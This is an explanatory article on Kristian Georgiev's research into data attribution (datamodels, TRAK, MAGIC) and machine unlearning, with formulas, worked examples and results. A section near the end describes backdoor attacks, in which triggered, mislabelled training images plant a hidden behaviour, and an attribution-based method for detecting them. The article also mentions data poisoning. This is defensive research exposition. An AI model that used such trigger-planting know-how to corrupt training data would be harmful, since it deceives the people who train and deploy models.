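# Kristian Georgiev on data attribution and machine unlearning

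## Georgiev's career and the ideas his work builds on

Kristian Georgiev is a machine learning researcher who studies how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Most of his recent papers, all co-written, concern data attribution or machine unlearning. Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given model output. Machine unlearning means undoing the effect of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch.

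The word "unlearning" covers two aims that people often confuse. Data unlearning makes a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, while capability removal makes a model unable to do something, regardless of which examples taught it. A language model could perfectly unlearn one article about a pathogen and still output all the facts in it, because other articles in its training data contained them too. In their unlearning experiments, Georgiev and his co-authors studied data unlearning in image classifiers.

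### Career and public statements

Georgiev grew up in Bulgaria and earned a joint degree in mathematics and computer science from MIT in 2021. His doctoral adviser there was Aleksander Mądry, whose group produced much of the work described below. Georgiev's homepage, which dates from the second year of his doctoral studies, lists his interests as the science of deep learning, adversarial robustness (how well a system holds up against deliberate interference) and privacy. According to ML Anthology's *Georgiev, Kristian*, his early papers cover reinforcement learning, networks with built-in symmetries, and privacy. Nearly all the papers listed there from 2023 on are about tracing model behaviour to training data or acting on the result.

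His MIT thesis, *Data Attribution* (2023), presents TRAK, a method that estimates attributions from a handful of trained models, where earlier methods needed thousands. It was probably a master's thesis on the way to the doctorate, since it came two years after his first degree. His main paper on unlearning, *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024), still gives MIT as his affiliation. It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 under the title *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) lists him as a contributor, without specifying contributors' roles. The card describes two models with downloadable weights, whose training data OpenAI had filtered for hazardous biosecurity material. Neither the card nor his homepage shows whether he has finished the doctorate or where he works now.

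Georgiev has said little in public about AI safety beyond the motives given in his papers and teaching material. The closest thing to a general statement is *Data Attribution at Scale* (2024), the notes he wrote with Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Sung Min Park for a tutorial at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the fourth chapter, *Data Attribution in the Wild*, the four give privacy as the motivation for unlearning, using the example of a user who accidentally uploads private information and wants the company to remove it from its models. They concede that attribution methods were not yet accurate enough to be reliable in large-scale settings, but expect them to become a standard part of the machine learning toolkit within five to ten years.

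In the unlearning paper, Georgiev and colleagues list a slightly wider range of uses for unlearning, including removing toxic, outdated or poisoned data, repairing copyright infringement and aligning language models. In a blog post about the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a language model to unlearn the text of Harry Potter. These are reasons for doing the research, and they are weak evidence of a position on AI risk.

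### What unlearning has to achieve

A training set S contains the examples from which a learning algorithm A produces a model. The forget set F is the part of S whose effect someone wants removed, and the retain set R is the rest of S. An oracle model is trained from scratch on R alone. The goal of unlearning is to imitate the oracle model, because the forget set cannot have influenced its behavior.

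A neural network's starting parameters are random, and the order of its training examples usually is too, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. The target for unlearning is therefore a distribution of oracle models, A(R). An unlearning algorithm U takes a trained model and a forget set F and returns a new model. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every possible forget set, U(A(S), F) has the same distribution as A(R).

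A simple way to meet this standard is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set. This takes more computation for larger models and must be repeated for every new request. Georgiev and colleagues note that in deep learning, attempts at exact unlearning are often computationally infeasible or reduce accuracy.

If data attribution could predict an oracle model's output on any input with little compute, one would know what the unlearned model should output without training the oracle. The tutorial's fourth chapter presents this as a general recipe with two steps: write the task in terms of model outputs, then use an attribution method's estimates in place of the outputs that would take too much compute to obtain. The same recipe can be used to choose training data and to work out how an attacker might poison it.

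Attribution can also help with debugging. The tutorial describes an image classifier that misclassified a photograph of a plane at sunset. The training images that most influenced this prediction suggested that the model had learned to associate sunsets with boats. Testing this hypothesis would require editing the sunset out of the photograph and checking whether the prediction changed.

### Datamodels and what they cost

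The predictions that unlearning requires come from datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022), before Georgiev's own work on the subject. A datamodel for an input x, such as a test photograph, is a function that takes a list of training examples and predicts what a model trained on exactly that list would output on x. Its prediction depends only on which examples are in the list, not on what they look like.

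This output is usually the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and a large one means the model is confident. Ilyas and colleagues preferred the margin to recording only whether each answer was right, because that discards the model's confidence and works poorly with their regression.

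In its linear form a datamodel is a sum, with one coefficient for each training example included:

f̂(S′) = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over all examples i in S′

Here S′ is any subset of the training set, β₀ is a constant, and βᵢ is the estimated effect on the margin of including example i. The predicted margin without a forget set is the predicted margin with all the data minus the sum of the forget set's coefficients. If the predicted margin with all the data is 2.0, and the forget set holds three images with coefficients 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the predicted margin without them is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The third image has a negative coefficient, so removing it raises the predicted margin by 0.1.

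Nobody can read these coefficients off a trained network. Ilyas and colleagues estimated them by brute force:

1. Draw many random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of it, for instance half.
2. Train a new model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record the margin of each model on x.
4. Find the coefficients that best predict the recorded margins from the lists of included examples.

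The last step is a linear regression with a penalty. It minimises the average squared error of f̂(Sⱼ) over the m subsets, plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. This assumes that a prediction about one photograph does not depend on every image in the training set. The researchers chose λ separately for each x by checking the predictions against models that the regression had not used.

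The same pool of trained models can be used for every x, because each model can be evaluated on all the images. This saves a lot of computation, but the method still requires training a very large number of models. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so each datamodel has 50,000 unknown coefficients. Each training run gives only one equation for them, and that equation is noisy because a second run on the same subset would have given a different margin. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. Including other subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million networks.

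They could do this only because the networks were tiny. Each took 17 seconds to train on a single graphics processor. A machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take it about a week. A single training run of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in OpenAI's card, took 2.1 million processor-hours, so repeating it even a hundred times to fit a regression is impractical.

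Training a deep network is far from linear, yet the linear datamodels were surprisingly accurate. On fresh random subsets, the correlation between their predictions and the expected margins was above 0.99. A datamodel describes the average behaviour of a training procedure over many runs, however, and any one model can depart from that average.

A datamodel fitted on random halves of the data also has to extrapolate to forget sets, which are typically small, particular groups of examples whose removal leaves nearly the whole training set in place. Ilyas and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation by using the coefficients to choose which images to remove. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make models answer wrongly by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the total. When they mislabelled the images instead, 35 were enough. This is strong evidence that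 the large coefficients identify examples that matter, but somewhat weaker evidence that the predicted size of an effect is right. Unlearning needs the size too, because it aims for a specific margin rather than just a lower one.

### Approximate unlearning and differential privacy

Since exact unlearning is so demanding, researchers usually settle for a relaxed version. An algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-approximate unlearning if, for every forget set F and every set O of possible models, both of these hold:

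Pr(U(A(S), F) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(R) ∈ O) + δ

Pr(A(R) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U(A(S), F) ∈ O) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and retraining produces a certain kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning must produce it between about 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. Someone who inspects the unlearned model can then infer hardly more about the forget set than they could from a model that was never trained on it. When both numbers are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning.

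Georgiev and colleagues remark that the resemblance to differential privacy is intentional. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical definition of privacy for algorithms that process personal data, and the US Census Bureau uses it to meet its legal duties. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one entry and any set O of outputs,

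Pr(M(X) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(X′) ∈ O) + δ

Differential privacy and approximate unlearning use the same inequality to compare different things. Differential privacy compares one algorithm's outputs on two datasets, X and X′. Because the datasets can be swapped, writing the inequality once covers both directions. Approximate unlearning compares two procedures, modifying an old model and training a new one. These can't be swapped, so the definition has to state both directions.

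For convex models, whose training problem has no misleading local solutions, there are fast algorithms that provably satisfy the definition. For large neural networks, methods with known guarantees tend to reduce accuracy substantially or require changes to the original training. Checking directly whether a method satisfies the definition is also impractical, because it would require comparing distributions over millions or billions of parameters for every possible forget set, so researchers test the model's outputs instead.

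### Private algorithms that tolerate corrupted data

Georgiev worked with differential privacy before he turned to unlearning. In *Privacy Induces Robustness*, Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) asked when a private algorithm is also robust, meaning that it still gives a good answer after an adversary has altered some of its data. Their adversary can look at the whole dataset and then replace a fixed fraction of the samples with arbitrary data.

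Their argument starts with an algorithm that is ε-differentially private with δ = 0 and that fails to give a good answer on the clean data with probability at most β. By the definition of privacy, changing one sample increases the probability of any outcome, including failure, by a factor of at most e^ε. The same factor applies to each further change, so after k changes the probability of failure is at most e^(εk) · β, where failure means an answer that would be bad for the original, clean data. If β is small enough, the algorithm still works.

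With 1,000 samples, ε = 0.1 and 20 corrupted samples, the factor is e², or about 7.4, so a failure probability of 0.001 rises to at most 0.0074. With 100 corrupted samples, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no useful limit. The bound reaches 1 at about 69 corrupted samples. For it to guarantee a failure probability below 1% with 100 corrupted samples, the algorithm would have to fail on clean data less than once in two million runs.

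The protection thus depends on the algorithm failing very rarely, which is hard to achieve. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times and combine the answers, but each run on the same data leaks more about it. A positive δ weakens the bound to e^(εk) · (β + kδ), and the values of δ common in the privacy literature are too large for this bound to be of much use against heavy corruption. Georgiev and Hopkins point out, though, that many of the best private algorithms in statistics do fail rarely enough, and are therefore automatically robust.

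The theorem also implies that a problem that is hard for robust algorithms must be hard for private algorithms that rarely fail. The main application is sparse mean estimation, which means estimating the average of data with d coordinates, knowing that only s coordinates of the average differ from zero. Georgiev and Hopkins showed that a private algorithm with unlimited running time can do this with about s log d samples. They also gave evidence that efficient private algorithms with very high success rates need about s² samples, though this evidence rests on a conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs. They built an efficient algorithm that comes close to the s² limit for some ranges of the parameters.

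Georgiev and Hopkins do not discuss unlearning, but their argument by a chain of single changes also applies to it. If a training algorithm is ε-differentially private with respect to deleting an example, then deleting k examples changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e^(εk). The unmodified model therefore already satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning, with εk in place of ε. That may be good enough for a handful of examples, but for a forget set of several hundred the guarantee is meaningless unless ε is very small. Ordinary training of neural networks is also not differentially private.

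## How to trace a model's output to training data or context

Fitting datamodels by regression takes too many training runs for large models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) keeps the datamodel's sum of one coefficient per training example, but calculates the coefficients from the gradients of a few trained models instead of by regression. An output's gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each model parameter.

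### How to measure the accuracy of an attribution

People often judge an attribution method by looking at the training examples it ranks highest. This is unreliable, because an image can look like the target without having affected the model's output on it. Park and colleagues proposed a test based on retraining, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Train models on random subsets of the training set, as when fitting a datamodel, and record their output on the example of interest.
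2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the true outputs.

An LDS of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means its order is no better than chance. Suppose four subsets lead to outputs of 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0, and the method predicts 11, 10, 12 and 15. It has swapped the two lowest subsets, so its LDS is 0.8. The predictions are also far too large, but this doesn't affect the score, which compares only ranks. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the size of an effect, as unlearning requires.

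Random variation between training runs also lowers the score. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets and averaged the five outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much noise remains after averaging. If the variance from random differences between runs is v times the variance from the choice of subset, averaging R runs multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by 1/√(1 + v/R). They measured a v of about 3.4 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, so with five runs even a perfect method would score only about 0.75. They correct for the noise by estimating it from as few as two runs per subset.

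### How TRAK works

Logistic regression, a simple linear model for yes-or-no questions, has a well-known formula for the approximate effect of removing one training example. TRAK treats a neural network as if it were such a model.

The calculation starts with an output function, which is the single number to trace back to the data. For a classifier this is the log-odds of the correct class:

f(z; θ) = log(p / (1 − p))

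Here z is an example with its label, θ is the list of the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The log-odds, f, play the same role as the margin in a datamodel. Written in terms of f, the usual training loss, −log p, becomes log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of logistic regression. A task with 1,000 classes thus becomes a single yes-or-no problem, the correct class against all the others.

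The output f is still a complicated function of the parameters, so TRAK replaces it with a linear approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

In this approximation, the network is a linear model whose input features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(z; θ*). A photograph is therefore represented by its gradient instead of its pixels.

A gradient has one entry for each model parameter, so it can have billions of entries. TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix P to shrink it to k numbers, φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*). In some of the CIFAR-10 experiments, k was 4,000. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss shows that random projection very probably leaves almost unchanged the inner products between gradients, which the logistic regression relies on.

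The next task is to estimate how the output on z would change if training example i were missing. Newton's method finds the minimum of a function by fitting a quadratic to it, jumping to the lowest point of the quadratic and repeating. Starting from the parameters for the full training set, a single jump already lands close to the parameters for the set without example i. For logistic regression this one-step estimate has an explicit formula. Park and colleagues dropped two terms from it that made little difference in practice, which leaves

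τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

In this formula, φᵢ is the projected gradient of training example i, Φ is the matrix whose rows are these gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example i. The score is large when z and example i have similar gradients. The matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many training examples share, because the other examples would still move the parameters in those directions without example i. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives less weight to examples whose correct class already has a high probability, because they have little effect on the parameters.

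Suppose k is 1 and there are three training examples, with projected gradients 2, 1 and −1 and probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Then ΦᵀΦ = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. For a target with φ(z) = 3, the scores are 0.5, 0.05 and −0.1. Removing the example with gradient 2 should lower the target's log-odds by about 0.5, and removing the one with gradient −1 should raise them by about 0.1.

To smooth out the differences between training runs, TRAK averages over M models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Using subsets helps with duplicates, whose effect is hard to see while a copy remains in the training set. Finally, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, much as the penalty does in a datamodel's regression. The complete formula is

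τ_TRAK(z) = S( [(1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ (ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹ Φₘᵀ] · [(1/M) Σₘ Qₘ], λ̂ )

The subscript m marks quantities that come from the m-th model. Qₘ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ. S is the shrinking step, and λ̂ is the amount of shrinking. Park and colleagues chose the λ̂ that gave the highest LDS on the models they had trained. The result is one score for each training example.

TRAK's derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Stopping early makes the attributions less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.10 after one pass through the data and 0.31 after 25. TRAK also assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects. It cannot explain differences between models that come only from the random seed.

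### What TRAK achieved in 2023

TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, a task in which a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question, but used 100 to 1,000 times less computation. With 100 models, its LDS on CIFAR-10 was about 0.36, similar to that of datamodels fitted on thousands of models but below that of the near-perfect ones fitted on 300,000. With 100 snapshots from only five training runs, the LDS was still 0.33.

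TRAK agreed less closely with datamodels on individual training images. Among images with a nonzero datamodel coefficient, the rank correlation between the coefficients and TRAK's scores was only 0.26, though the other fast methods tested were near zero. TRAK scores from 100 models worked about as well as datamodels from 50,000 for choosing which training images to remove to make a model misclassify a photograph.

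Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples that TRAK scored highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. The similarity that the model assigned to the pair, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair, as measured by CLIP, lowered it by 0.11.

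The results for language models were mixed. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on short texts labeled with the facts they state. They tested whether TRAK could find the texts that state a fact the model had learned. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the method always ranks a correct text first and 0.5 if it always ranks one second. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn, an older gradient method, scored 0.09. BM25, a standard text-search method that compares words without using the model, scored 0.77.

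When Park and colleagues removed the texts that each method had found and retrained the model, the methods' ranking reversed. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell by 34% with TRAK's selection and by 10% with BM25's. Removing every text labelled as stating the facts lowered it by only 12%. A model can also learn a fact from texts that don't state it, by combining two of them or by inferring from a sentence about Bulgaria that a person from Korea is probably called Korean. Park and colleagues concluded that finding a source that supports a statement is a different task from finding what caused a model to output it. The experiment supports this, but it covered only 50 questions.

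### Accuracy since 2023

The largest improvement came from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), by two of Georgiev's former co-authors. It computes the influence function exactly. The influence function is the rate at which an output changes as one training example's weight in the loss changes. TRAK approximates this rate from trained models, whereas MAGIC calculates it by working backwards through every step of the training run. MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it predicts how one particular model would have behaved if trained on different data.

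When a random 1% of the training data was removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. It scored 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B on instruction fine-tuning data, where the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well, while TRAK's predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Part of the gap probably arises because TRAK estimates the average over many training runs, while this test concerns a single run.

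MAGIC takes longer the more outputs it has to trace, because each needs its own pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image this took 15 minutes on a single processor, much faster than TRAK, but TRAK can reuse most of its work for the next image. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Its accuracy declines as more data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured an accuracy of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5%.

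Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by tracing weighted combinations of outputs and then reconstructing the result for each output. Their best method used 100 backward passes for 500 outputs, a fifth as many as MAGIC, and was about half as accurate. It scored 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on a small language model, where MAGIC scored 0.995.

Large language models are too big to retrain hundreds of times to check attributions for their pretraining. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced outputs of a model with eight billion parameters to a training set of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method, TrackStar, is related to TRAK and scales all gradients to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients cannot dominate. To test it, they trained the finished model for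 one more step on each highly ranked passage and measured whether the correct answer became more probable. TrackStar did best on this test, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. An extra step at the end of training only roughly approximates the effect of removing the passage from the start.

Chang and colleagues also showed that the fact-tracing results depend heavily on the number of candidates. Their version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401, close to the original result, with about 300 candidate texts per question, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences.

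Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified part of the reason in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. As they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. This is partly due to the factor 1 − pᵢ, which gives almost no weight to the words that state a fact once the model is confident about it. Averaging over a whole document dilutes the signal further.

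Yu and colleagues tested TRAK on the benchmark that Park and colleagues had used. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 8%, or by 40% when they dropped the factor. The 8% drop is well below the 34% in the original paper, so the result seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact. The training examples ranked highest by influence methods were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on several practical tasks for language models. No method was best on every task, and simpler tools such as text classifiers sometimes did as well or better.

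Attribution can be very accurate for a few outputs of a model that is practical to train several times. For full-scale pretraining, it is better to treat a high attribution score as a lead to investigate than as proof that a training example caused the output.

### Attribution for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, often 1,000. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) attribute individual steps, rather than the finished image, to training data. One training image may have shaped the background and another the animal in front, and such features tend to appear within a short stretch of steps. In one example, where steps count down from 1,000, the chance that the result would be a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. A training image can also help at an early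 step and hurt at a later one. Attributing single steps makes the computation feasible, because the gradient of each step needs only one backward pass through the network.

At step t the partly denoised image could still turn into many different final images. Georgiev and colleagues ask which training images make the model more likely to produce the images in this range. To apply TRAK, they changed its ingredients as follows:

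- Generating many possible final images would take too long, so they use the model's one-step estimate of the average final image.
- The output function is the model's error when it has to remove fresh noise from that estimate, with as much noise as is normal at step t. A low error stands in for a high probability of generating the image.
- Each training image contributes the gradient of its own training loss, averaged over several random draws of noise and steps. This avoids computing a separate gradient for every pixel.

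The projection, the matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and the averaging over models stay the same. The factor 1 − pᵢ drops out because the gradient of the loss already reflects how much an example influences the parameters.

To check the scores, they took 50 generated images for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For each image, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at step 400, retrained the model, and used the new model only for steps 400 to 300. This changed the range of final images more than removing the training images that looked most similar. In another CIFAR-10 test, they used the retrained model for every step, starting from the same noise, and removing TRAK's selection again changed the image more. This is good evidence that the scores capture more than resemblance. However, they didn't compare TRAK with any other attribution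 method here, and the models were much smaller than commercial image generators.

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a different method. It makes the model unlearn the generated image by increasing the model's loss on that image while protecting unrelated concepts. It then identifies the training images whose loss changes most as the influential ones. Retraining without those images confirmed that the method improved on earlier methods.

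### Backdoors, disadvantaged groups and prompts

Georgiev and his co-authors also used attribution to look for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds training images that contain a small pattern, the trigger, and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model then gives that label whenever the trigger appears. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Georgiev, argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without an assumption about the data, because the training algorithm treats a trigger that predicts "cat" the same way it treats whiskers.

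The detection algorithm relies on the assumption that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. The algorithm uses datamodels to estimate these effects, then searches for a group of training examples that strongly support one another. It has a theoretical guarantee and worked well in tests on image classifiers. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, though, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the algorithm may flag harmless images.

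Attribution can also improve a model's accuracy on groups where it performs poorly. Jain, Hamidieh, Georgiev and colleagues introduced D3M in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024). It uses TRAK to estimate how each training example affects performance on the groups with the highest loss, then removes the most harmful examples and retrains the model. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group after removing relatively few examples, whereas balancing the groups can mean discarding much of the dataset. The standard version doesn't need group labels for the training data, but it needs them for a separate validation set, so someone must already know which groups to check.

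ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed with Georgiev, attributes an answer to the prompt rather than to training data. For example, it can help a user who asks a language model about a long article see which sentences the answer relied on. ContextCite leaves out random sets of sentences and measures how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a sparse linear model, in which most sentences get a weight of zero. This is the datamodel procedure with sentences in place of training examples, and each measurement needs one run of the model instead of a new training run. About 32 runs were often enough to identify the important sentences. However, a linear model can miss redundancy. If two sentences state the same fact, leaving out either one may barely change the answer.

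*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to train a model to report which supplied information, such as a search result or a user's suggestion, influenced its answer. The model first answers a question and states what information it relied on. The procedure then measures how much each piece actually influenced the answer, corrects the model's statement to match, and trains the model on the corrected version.

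## How to unlearn training data by datamodel matching

Datamodel matching (DMM) fine-tunes a trained model until its outputs match those that datamodels predict for the oracle model. Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *Attribute-to-Delete*. Georgiev is the first of the paper's four equal contributors, alongside Roy Rinberg, Sung Min Park and Shivam Garg.

### The missing targets problem

Most unlearning methods for neural networks also fine-tune the trained model. The model already fits the forget set, and training only on the retain set barely changes its outputs on the forget set. Many methods therefore add gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, while using gradient descent to keep the loss on the retain set low.

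Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the value it would have in an oracle model, and nobody knows that value without training one. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem and credit Jamie Hayes and colleagues with identifying it. When Georgiev's group applied SCRUB, a leading gradient ascent method, to CIFAR-10, the model's outputs on many forgotten images came close to the oracle's and then moved away. This happened at different times for different images, so no single stopping time suited them all.

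The loss should hardly rise on some forgotten examples. In their blog post, Georgiev, Park and colleagues quote a line from Harry Potter about a man who makes telephone calls and shouts. A model trained without the books might still predict it well, because similar sentences occur in many other texts. Removing the forget set can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble it.

### The procedure

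Suppose first that the oracle's outputs are known. Oracle matching then works as follows:

1. Take the forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
2. For each of these examples, look up the scores that the oracle gives to the classes.
3. Adjust the trained model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its scores and the oracle's.
4. Repeat for a few passes through the examples.

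Once the scores agree, the squared difference is zero and further training leaves the model alone. The procedure needs only the oracle's outputs on a limited number of examples, and datamodels can predict those. The predicted output for an example x is

h(x) = f(x) − the sum of βᵢ over all examples i in F

Here f(x) is the trained model's current output, F is the forget set, and βᵢ is the coefficient of forgotten example i in the datamodel for x. DMM is oracle matching with h(x) as the target.

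Suppose an image has a margin of 4.0 and the three images in the forget set have coefficients of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. Subtracting the sum of the coefficients, 1.2, from the margin gives a target of 2.8. (DMM sets a target for each class score instead of the margin, but the arithmetic is the same.) If fine-tuning lowers the margin too far, for instance to 2.5, minimizing the squared difference from the target raises it again.

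Gradient ascent would push the margin past its target of 2.8, and push harder the further the margin fell. In a two-class classifier, the strength of this push equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong class, which is about 0.02 at a margin of 4.0, 0.06 at 2.8, 0.5 at 0 and 0.95 at −3.

A developer could also keep the old model and subtract the coefficients from its outputs whenever someone uses it. Georgiev and colleagues call this DM-Direct. It predicted the oracle's outputs well, but it requires a new datamodel for every new input. Keeping the old model may also be unacceptable if the reason for unlearning is privacy.

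### How KLoM and U-LiRA measure unlearning

According to Georgiev and colleagues, the strongest earlier test of unlearning was U-LiRA. It is a membership-inference test, in which an adversary uses a model's outputs to infer what the model was trained on. The adversary sees the output on one image and guesses whether the model unlearned that image or was never trained on it. The unlearning counts as perfect if the guesses are right only half the time.

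A model reduced to random guessing passes this test, because its outputs are equally uninformative for unlearned and unseen images. In the researchers' CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate achieved a nearly perfect U-LiRA score while the model's accuracy on new images fell by 20%.

They proposed KL divergence of margins (KLoM), which compares unlearned models with oracle models directly:

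1. Train 100 oracle models without the forget set.
2. Train 100 models on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. For one image, record the margins of all 200 models and make a histogram with 20 bins for each group.
4. Add up p · ln(p/q) over the bins, where p is the share of oracle models in a bin and q is the share of unlearned models.

Identical histograms give a score of zero. Empty bins count as 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the score at about 12. If the oracle models are split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models are all in one of them, the score is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.00001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/1), or about 5.1. A model that guesses at random scores badly because its margins are far from those of accurate oracle models.

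Georgiev and colleagues computed KLoM separately for images in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of new images. They reported the 95th percentile of each, so that good results on most images would not hide bad ones on a few. KLoM requires about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA.

The KLoM score depends on the choice of bins, however. The researchers cut off margins at −100 and 100 before binning them, but did not specify whether the bins divide that range equally. If they do, each bin is 10 wide, and margins of 2.8 and 4.0 count the same in the score. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used KLoM for larger networks on CIFAR-100, with only 10 bins and fewer models, so its scores are not comparable with those for DMM.

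KLoM also tests only outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a language model can match an oracle's outputs and still relearn the forget set faster than the oracle does.

### Results on image classifiers

Georgiev and colleagues tested DMM on two small image classifiers. The first was a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three of these sets were random, and six contained related images, such as dogs facing the same way. The second was a ResNet-18 trained on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet, with three forget sets, one of 500 random images and two of 200 images from a single subgroup of a class.

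The older methods had an advantage in tuning. The researchers chose the best settings for each older method separately for every forget set, but after an initial search for DMM, they varied only the size of the retain sample and the number of passes.

Matching true oracle outputs brought the models close to the oracle using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% of that compute to do as well on the forget set. DMM, which has to predict the oracle's outputs, did nearly as well as matching the true outputs. The older methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

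The models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows how some of the older methods failed:

| Method | Lowest accuracy across the nine forget sets | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.9% | 88.5% |
| Gradient descent on the retain set | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| SCRUB | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| Full retraining (oracle) | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| DMM | 89.5% | 89.9% |

On one forget set of 500 related images, gradient ascent produced a model barely more accurate than guessing among ten classes. Gradient descent preserved accuracy but left the outputs on the forget set almost unchanged. DMM's models were about one percentage point more accurate than the oracle, which is also a small error because the aim is to imitate the oracle.

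DMM's largest errors were on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning partly reverses overfitting. The original model and an oracle both fit the retain set unusually closely because they were trained on it, but fine-tuning seems to loosen the original model's fit.

Further experiments tested which parts of the method matter. A retain sample of 4% of the training set, or 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, was enough. Another experiment kept only each image's coefficient for itself, its self-influence, and ignored the effects of other images. This made no difference for random forget sets, whose images have little to do with one another. It worked much worse for related images, such as photos of dogs, because each forgotten image also affects the model's outputs on the others. Multiplying all the self-influences by a constant did not fix this.

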